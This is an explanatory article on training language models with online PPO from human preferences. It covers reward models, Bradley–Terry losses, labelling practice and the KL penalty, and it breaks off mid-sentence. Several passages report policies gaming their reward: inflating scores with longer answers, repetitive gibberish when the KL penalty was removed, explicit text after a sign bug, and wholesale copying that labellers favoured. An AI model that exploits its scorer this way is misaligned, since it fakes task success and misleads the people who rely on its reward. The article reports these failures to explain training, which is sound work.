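# Online PPO for training language models on human preferences, and why it came before DPO

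## Language models as policies and the stages of preference training

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that researchers at OpenAI published in 2017 and began applying to language models in 2019. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A language model's actions are the pieces of text it writes. No formula measures whether an answer is helpful, so researchers usually ask people to compare answers, train a second network to predict their choices, and use that network to score the model's answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Their labellers preferred answers from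 an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### Writing a response as a series of decisions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, worked with a version of GPT-2 whose vocabulary held 50,257 of them. The text that the model receives is the prompt, x, and its continuation is the response, y. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw produces a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

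$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes, and $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before position t. π stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a language model already fits this definition.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) summarizes the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because appending a given token to a given text can have only one result. The reward is zero at every step until the response ends, when it equals the response's score.

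Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the policy writes "It", "is", "Canberra" and the end-of-sequence token. That episode has four actions. The first three get no reward, and the fourth gets a score of, say, 1.7 for the whole response. The score doesn't show which token earned it, although a person can see that "Canberra" mattered and "It" hardly did. Many applications of reinforcement learning use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) sets it to 1, so that a score at the end of a long summary counts in full for the first token too.

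*From r to Q* (2024) compares the token-level process with a "contextual bandit", in which the prompt is the situation, the entire response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a bandit environment, but they apply a penalty at each token and train a network to predict reward during the response, so they used both descriptions. The same policies count as good under either description, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The descriptions differ in how they assign credit. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that simpler algorithms give every token in a response the same credit, while PPO calculates a separate figure for each.

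### The three stages

Preference training starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the internet. Given a question, such a model may answer it or continue with more questions.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the pretrained model to imitate example responses that people wrote for a set of prompts. Training raises the probability of each token in an example, given the tokens before it. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. But as Stiennon and colleagues point out, the training objective does not distinguish an important error, such as inventing a fact, from the harmless choice of one synonym over another. Good examples are also expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

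The second stage uses those comparisons to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Each training example has a prompt, two or more responses, and a human judgement of which is better. Training pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 prompts at this stage and showed labellers between four and nine responses to rank for each.

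The third stage is reinforcement learning, which takes the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts and produces the final policy. The prompts need no example responses or labels, and InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts in this stage. The policy generates the responses and the reward model scores them, so the amount of training no longer depends directly on how much people can read. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million episodes of PPO with 60,000 human labels for summarisation and as few as 5,000 for stylistic tasks.

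The second and third stages can alternate. People compare responses from the improved policy, and a new reward model replaces the old one. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons were of responses from the supervised models.

### The four networks

A standard PPO run uses at least four networks, according to *Efficient RLHF* (2023). Two are trained during the run and two stay frozen.

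| Network | Usual starting point | During the run | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, or actor | The SFT model | Learns | Responses, and the log-probability of each token in them |
| Reference policy | The SFT model | Frozen | Its own log-probabilities for the same tokens, from which to measure drift |
| Reward model | The output of stage two | Frozen | One score for each response |
| Value model, or critic | The reward model | Learns | At each token, a prediction of the total reward still to come |

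*HetRL* (2025) describes the order of steps in one iteration. The policy first generates responses to a batch of prompts. The reference policy, the reward model and the value model then each process these prompts and responses. Finally, training updates the weights of the policy and the value model using the results, and the next batch begins.

The reward model scores a finished response, while the value model predicts, partway through a response, the reward the current policy will receive. The value model therefore has to keep training as the policy changes. The two are easy to confuse because both output numbers and the value model often starts as a copy of the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues kept the value model's weights entirely separate from the policy's, because otherwise early updates to the value model could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

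The networks need not be the same size. Stiennon and colleagues used one size for the policy, reward model and value model. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even with their 175-billion-parameter policy, because it saved computation and they had found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), have no value model. GRPO instead compares several responses to the same prompt with one another.

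### The objective

The run looks for a policy whose responses score well and which stays close to the reference policy. In symbols, it maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \,\big]$$

The first term is the average score r that the reward model gives to the policy's responses to the training prompts. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. The person running the training chooses its weight, β, and a larger β allows less drift. The penalty is included because the reward model learned from a limited range of responses, and its scores are less reliable outside that range.

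KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. In words, it is the average log-ratio of two models' probabilities, over samples from the first model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and is never negative, although the log-ratio for a single response can be negative, as it is for the second response here. Averaging over the reference policy's samples instead gives about 0.22, so the order of the two models matters.

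Nobody can add up this average over every possible response, so a run estimates it from the responses it has. Ziegler and colleagues folded the penalty into the score, giving each response the modified reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

whose average is exactly J. Ouyang and colleagues went on to add another term for most of their InstructGPT models, which rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. They did so because PPO alone had made the model worse on some standard language benchmarks.

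### Learning through sampled tokens

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through each operation in the network to compute how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss. This requires the loss to be a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights, as *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) explains. Sampling a token breaks this condition, because a small change to one weight may move the probability of "Canberra" from 0.600 to 0.601, but the sampled token either stays "Canberra" or changes to another word. The reward model is differentiable, but its input is the sampled tokens, so backpropagation cannot continue from its score back to the policy's weights.

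The way round is to differentiate the probabilities and leave the tokens alone. The expected reward for a prompt is the sum, over all responses, of π(y|x) times R(x, y). The derivative of a probability equals that probability times the derivative of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is again an average over sampled responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x, y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

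This is the basic policy gradient, which also goes by the name REINFORCE. The run samples some responses, scores them, and raises the log-probability of every token in a response in proportion to R, or lowers it where R is negative. The method uses only the value of the score and never its derivative, so the scorer could as well be a person or a program that runs tests. (R also depends on θ, through the penalty. The extra term this creates averages to zero, because a model's probabilities always sum to one.)

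A model with two responses, A and B, again illustrates the formula. A single weight z sets the probability of A to 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the responses are equally likely when z = 0. At that point, the derivative of the sampled response's log-probability with respect to z is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, the average of score times derivative is 0.25. Differentiating the expected score directly gives the same value.

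Now suppose A scores 11 and B scores 10. The average is still 0.25, but the individual samples contribute 5.5 and −5, so the estimate from a small batch could easily point the wrong way. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from both scores keeps the average the same and makes each sample contribute exactly 0.25. Estimates from real responses are much noisier because each response involves a separate draw for every token, and Schulman and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. The value model is meant to supply a good baseline at every token. PPO builds on this gradient by weighting each token by how much better it turned out than the value model predicted, and by limiting how far one batch can move the policy.

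### Two meanings of "online"

Researchers use "online" in two senses, and results about one are often cited as if they were about the other. In the first sense, training is online when the current policy generates the responses during the run. In the second, it is online when people keep labeling new responses as the policy changes.

Ziegler and colleagues used "online" to describe how they collected labels. In their online runs, they kept sending the changing policy's samples to labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times. In their offline runs, the reward model learned only from the original model's responses. PPO generated fresh responses in both. Labellers preferred the online version 71% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts, but the two versions did about equally well on the simpler style tasks. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues moved to what they called the offline setting,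 sending labellers large batches of comparisons and retraining between batches. Their PPO runs were still online in the sense that every summary they trained on came from the current policy.

Researchers still use "online" in two senses, even within one company. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, a Google DeepMind study, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used it to mean training on responses sampled from the current policy. Both sides of their comparison relied on the same fixed preference data, and only the online side sampled new responses. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also from Google DeepMind, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used it to mean collecting new labels during training, as does *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). What Asghari and colleagues call "offline RLHF" fits a reward model once and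 then trains the policy on its own new responses, which Tang and colleagues call online. Asghari and colleagues used a large reward model to simulate the human judges, and their main result is that fewer than 20,000 labels gathered during training matched offline RLHF with 200,000. This is evidence for fresh labels and careful exploration, but it doesn't directly show whether a policy should train on its own responses when the labels are fixed.

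From here on, online training means training on responses that the current policy generates during the run, regardless of where the labels come from. Offline training means training on a fixed set of responses collected beforehand. *BPO* (2024) distinguishes online training from "on-policy" training, which is slightly narrower because it uses only responses from the exact policy it is updating. PPO is nearly, but not strictly, on-policy. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over each batch, and after the first update the policy was no longer exactly the one that had generated the responses.

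*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is offline in both senses. DPO trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It also needs no value model, so only the policy and its frozen reference remain. DPO sets out to optimise the same objective, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence.

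## Training the reward model

To build a reward model, researchers sample responses to a set of prompts and ask people which they prefer. They take a copy of the language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, train it to predict the preferences, and shift its scores to a standard level. PPO trains the policy on these scores and doesn't use the human judgements directly, so any mistakes in the labels or the fit carry over to the policy.

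### Asking people to compare

Ziegler and colleagues at first asked labellers to rate each response from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but two good labellers often used the scale differently, so the team had to convert their ratings before combining them. When many ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Ratings also drifted during training, as labellers got used to the changing policy's output. Comparisons avoid the problem of scale, and on synthetic tasks they were almost as useful as ratings. The team eventually chose to show labellers four responses and ask for the best, because a labeller who has already read a long prompt can judge extra responses with little extra effort.

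The responses that labellers compare should resemble what the policy will write during PPO, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike its training data. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare human-written summaries, samples from supervised models, samples that an earlier reward model had picked as best, and samples from earlier PPO policies. The dataset grew from about 11,000 comparisons for the first reward model to about 65,000 for the last, and just under a quarter of the comparisons in the final set included a PPO summary.

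Human preference labels are noisy. When two researchers on Ziegler's team each picked the best of four Reddit summaries, they agreed 61% of the time. A researcher and a hired labeller agreed 38% of the time, where random picks would agree 25% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers more closely, and report that labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Those comparisons had only two options, so chance agreement was 50%, and all the summaries came from one supervised model. Over the whole training set, the team estimated that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time.

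Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more of them. The reward model did better with low-confidence labels than without them, and leaving out the less reliable labellers did not improve it.

### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of beating another item is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, where r is its score, then

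$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to". The second form comes from dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Each point multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

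Because the gaps between scores add, if people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. It can't represent a cycle in which people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It also gives each response a single score for all labellers, so it treats real differences in their tastes as noise.

Training looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of all the choices together is a product with one factor per comparison. Its logarithm is a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

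$$\mathrm{loss}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, φ is the reward model's weights, and D is the set of comparisons. A pair with equal scores has a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2, the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap (the preferred response's score minus the other's) is σ(gap) − 1. This is −0.12 when the preferred response leads by 2 and −0.88 when it trails by 2, so pairs that the network ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training.

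If 73 out of 100 labellers prefer A to B, widening the gap between the rewards for A and B lowers the loss on 73 labels and raises it on 27. The two effects balance at a gap of 1, where the model predicts a 73% preference for A. Most comparisons have only one label, however, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap grows. A network that trains on it long enough becomes very confident about a choice that another labeller might have reversed.

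For a choice among four responses, Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea with four strengths in place of two. If b is the response that the labeller picked, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The paper prints this equation without the minus sign. Minimising the printed version would train the network to give the chosen response the lowest score. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the labeller has a 61% chance of picking the first response, and the loss if they do is 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to the pairwise loss.

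Picking the best of four responses leaves the order of the other three unknown. Ouyang and colleagues had full rankings, which give a preference for every pair, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. They dropped ties and averaged the pairwise loss over the pairs from each prompt. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the weights on the same response eight times. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. This also reduced computation, because the network processed each response once instead of once per pair.

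### Building and fitting the network

A language model's last layer takes a vector that summarises the text so far and produces a score for each token in the vocabulary. To make a reward model, researchers replace that layer with a scalar head, a linear layer with one output. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, the vector has 4,096 numbers, so the head has about that many weights. The head starts out random, and training adjusts it together with the rest of the network.

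The reward model normally computes the score from the vector at the last token of the response. A language model processes text from left to right, so the vector at each position reflects only the text up to that point, and only the last one reflects the whole response. A score taken from an earlier position could miss, for example, a final sentence that contradicts the first. Liu, Shi and Sun note that the head can instead use a pooled summary of all the positions.

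| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Best of four | Better of two | Ranking of four to nine |
| Starting network | Original language model | Supervised model | GPT-3 after tuning on public language datasets |
| Learning rate | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1.3B), 5 × 10⁻⁶ (6.7B) | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 8 (style) or 32 (summaries) | 64 | 64 prompts, up to 2,304 pairs |
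| Passes over the data | One | One | One |
| Scores after normalising | Mean 0, variance 1 on the original model's samples | Mean 0 on reference summaries | Mean 0 on labellers' demonstrations |

Reward models start from an existing language model because scoring a response requires understanding it. The starting point is usually the SFT model, which already handles the prompts and the style of response that the reward model will score. Ouyang and colleagues describe starting from the SFT model in their main text, but report in the appendix that their final reward model came from a GPT-3 tuned on public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and that starting from the SFT model or plain GPT-3 gave similar results. More recently, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found larger differences between starting points. It compared reward models trained from many open models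 and found that abilities from earlier training carried over. On mathematics, reward models trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 outperformed those trained from 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

All three OpenAI teams trained for one epoch, or one pass over the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference, but extra epochs quickly worsened the loss on held-out data. Malik and colleagues had different results. Eight of their eighteen best reward models had trained for two epochs, and several of those trained for more than one also worked well in PPO. One epoch is a sensible default, and testing on held-out data will show whether a second helps. The random starting weights and the order of the data also affect the result, so Stiennon and colleagues trained with three to ten random seeds and kept the reward model that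 did best on validation data.

The final step is to normalise the scores. The pairwise loss depends only on the gaps between scores, so it can't determine their average level, and a newly trained reward model might give typical responses a score of 40 or −3. In principle this offset doesn't change which policy is best, but a large one makes the gradient estimates noisier until the value model has learned to predict it, as in the earlier example with scores of 11 and 10. Subtracting the average score on a fixed set of responses removes the offset and gives zero a meaning. In InstructGPT, a positive score meant that the reward model rated a response above the average human demonstration.

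Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the variance, because they replaced the reward model repeatedly during a run and wanted its scale to stay the same. Unlike shifting, rescaling changes the balance between reward and KL penalty. Halving every score changes it exactly as doubling β would, so a β chosen for one reward model may not suit another. After rescaling, a gap of 1 between two scores also no longer corresponds to a 73% preference.

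### Why the reward model is a separate network

The policy and the reward model often start from the same weights. Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine them into one network with two heads, one to choose tokens and the other to score responses. This would have saved computation, and they hoped that what the network learned from reinforcement learning would also improve its scoring enough to keep the policy from exploiting it.

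"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports a failed attempt to train the reward model and the policy with shared weights, and attributes the failure to an imbalance in the data. The reward model had at most 60,000 labels, while the policy had 2 million episodes, more than 30 per label. Policy updates changed the shared weights, so keeping the reward scores accurate would have required many passes over the same labels, and the network would have overfitted to them. With a separate reward model, one pass over the labels is enough, and policy updates don't change its scores.

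### Measuring a reward model

The standard measure of a reward model is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data and about 1.8 points with each doubling of model size. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about 11.

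Disagreement between people limits the reward model's accuracy. On summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the reward model of that size agreed with a labeller 70% of the time, and two labellers agreed with each other 71% of the time. On summaries from the finished PPO policy, the reward model's agreement with labellers fell to 62%, and agreement between labellers fell to about 60%. The comparisons had probably become harder, so the drop isn't clear evidence that the reward model had failed.

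A reward model could also learn preferences specific to the labellers in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested for this by splitting their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the preferences of the held-out labellers with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on.

A reward model can be accurate on average and still make a consistent error. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so about as often as people preferred the improved version (89%). When the edit made it shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 63% of the time (66% in the paper's appendix).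 The model was therefore biased towards longer summaries. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the 1.3-billion-parameter model usually gave a summary a higher score when the irrelevant question "What should I do?" was added at the end, probably because so many of the other posts in the dataset are requests for advice.

PPO can exploit errors like these. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes and found that the policy raised its score from a 7-billion-parameter reward model by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, response lengths stayed much more stable and the policy did better on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, even after its scores were corrected for style.

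### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

A more accurate reward model produces a better policy only up to a point. Malik and colleagues built a benchmark on which a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, then used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor policies. But reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality if they came from the same model family as the policy and had trained on similar prompts. When either condition failed, the policy did much worse, and some of the top-scoring reward models barely improved it. Benchmark scores were much better at predicting performance in best-of-N sampling, where the reward model only picks the best of several finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models.

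*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the difference. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, scores of 1 and 0 gave a gradient of 0.25. Scores of 0.1 and 0 keep the same order but give a gradient of 0.025. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy improves slowly, however accurate the ranking.

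To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models, after putting all the scores on a common scale. They built one reward model to be perfectly accurate but with its scores squeezed close together. In the same number of epochs, it improved the policy less than reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. After one epoch, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the spread of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation is largely due to the artificial reward model, and they tested only a handful of reward models. They also used another reward model's scores as the measure of "true" quality, and trained the policy with a simpler relative of PPO. In longer runs, training with the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner and sometimes did harm,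 so accuracy still affects how long training can keep improving the policy.

Two studies from 2026 also find that accuracy is a weak predictor of the trained policy's performance, and they propose other measures. *R-Align* studies reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and reports that checking both the reasoning and the verdict predicts the policy's performance much better. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* weights each wrong ranking by how much harm it would do in training. This usually improves the correlation with the policy's performance, though the correlation can still be weak. Accuracy is most useful for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues advise using the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train a new one from the policy's own model family, instead of downloading the high-scoring model. A short PPO run with each remaining candidate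 is then the most direct test.

### Collecting labels during the run or in batches

When Ziegler and colleagues collected labels throughout the run to keep the reward model up to date with the policy, they scheduled most of them early. Halfway through the episodes, labellers had supplied three quarters of the labels due after the start. Training paused whenever labelling fell behind schedule. Each time they retrained the reward model, they started again from the original language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far.

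The evidence that this helped is weaker than the 71% preference on Reddit summaries suggests. That figure appears in the paper's introduction, but its table of human evaluations gives 64% for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles. The paper also cautions that an advantage on ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference summary, could be "largely noise", because runs varied and repeating many of them with human labellers was too expensive. In the human evaluation table, the Reddit model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except by such noise.

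Collecting labels online clearly made the engineering harder. Labelling, reward-model training and PPO ran as one system, so a bug in any of them stopped everything, and the team often had to switch to offline data to find it. Quality control was affected most, because by the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, the reward model had already been trained on some of that worker's labels.

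The summarisation models trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy. On Reddit posts, 71% of their sentences came whole from the source, and on news articles 98% did. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, yet they slightly preferred a baseline that repeated the first three sentences of the text. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Copying does keep a summary accurate, and 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model had no unsupported statements, compared with 8 of 30 from a supervised one. But copying is also quick to check, and the researchers suspect that some labellers judged summaries mainly by whether they copied. Held-out accuracy could not have exposed the problem, because the held-out labels came from the same people, who judged those summaries the same way.

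Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches, with the reward model frozen while PPO runs, was the better compromise. Batching leaves time to check the labels before using them and makes it possible to debug each part separately. Stiennon and colleagues repeated a standard comparison between summaries from a supervised model and human-written ones in most of their batches to see whether labellers' standards were drifting. They also answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback.

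Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy copied slightly less from the source than the supervised model did. Batching alone can't explain this, because the team also changed the instructions, trained the labellers and started PPO from a supervised model. The last change may have mattered a great deal, since in the 2019 experiments it cut whole-sentence copying from 71% to 6% on Reddit and from 98% to 30% on news, while labels were still arriving during training.

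## The KL penalty and the reference policy

PPO raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. The KL penalty counters this by lowering the reward as the policy drifts from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from Jaques and colleagues, who in 2017 fine-tuned a sequence model with rewards based on music theory and in 2019 applied related methods to dialogue.

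### What the penalty is for

The KL penalty keeps responses in the range where the reward model is reliable. It also helps to preserve variety, since a policy that gives the same response to every prompt has usually drifted far from a normal language model. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, labellers picked the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation of a passage of fiction, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

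*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* also reports a run without the KL penalty. In place of human judges, it used a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, whose score was the log-odds that a text was positive. The policy learned to continue three unrelated passages with the same string, which included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability, according to the classifier, that the text was positive.

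An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, did not fix the problem. The policy wrote slightly more varied gibberish and scored about as well. An identity that appears in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

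H(π) is the policy's entropy. The other term is high when the policy writes responses that the reference policy would also be likely to write. An entropy bonus includes only H(π), so a policy that writes varied nonsense can still get a high bonus. The KL penalty includes both terms, so it also penalizes nonsense, which the reference policy is unlikely to write.

The KL penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward favours. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the policy stayed close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only explicit text, in fluent English, even when the prompt was innocent.

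### The policy that maximises the objective

For each prompt, the objective (average reward minus β times the KL divergence) has an exact solution. Consider the policy that multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

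Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy being trained, π, appears only in the second term. The divergence in that term reaches its minimum, zero, when π = π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

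Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of its reward gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. These add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The table compares this result with those for other values of β, with the divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

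| β | First response | Second response | Third response | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.465 | 0.308 | 0.227 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, always giving the third response would be worse than not training. The reward would be 2 and the penalty 1.61, for a total of 0.39, while the untrained reference policy gets 0.70 and the optimal policy gets 1.03. At β = 0.1, the penalty for always giving the third response is only 0.16, and the optimal policy gives that response nearly all the probability.

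If one response scores one point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing it rather than the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a one-point gap also means that people prefer the higher-scoring response at odds of 2.7 to 1. So if β = 1 and the reward model's scores have not been rescaled, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by the human odds, while a smaller β exaggerates the human preference.

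Ziegler and colleagues gave this solution in 2019, with a proportionality sign in place of Z. They used it to measure how close PPO came to the best possible result.

### Why nobody can compute Z

With three responses, Z is a sum of three terms. In the 2019 style tasks, each continuation had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so nearly 10¹¹³ continuations were possible. Computing Z for one prompt would mean running the reward model on all of them, and each prompt has its own Z.

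When the drift is small, sampling can be used to estimate the reward of the best policy at a given divergence. Ziegler and colleagues did this by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. PPO was still well short of this estimate after two million episodes, but longer training closed most of the gap. At larger divergences, the estimate needed more samples than they could practically draw, because Z depends increasingly on a few responses with very high scores as β falls. If the reference policy produces such a response once in a billion samples, a million samples will almost certainly miss it.

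Working token by token moves the difficulty elsewhere. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, give the solution for a single token:

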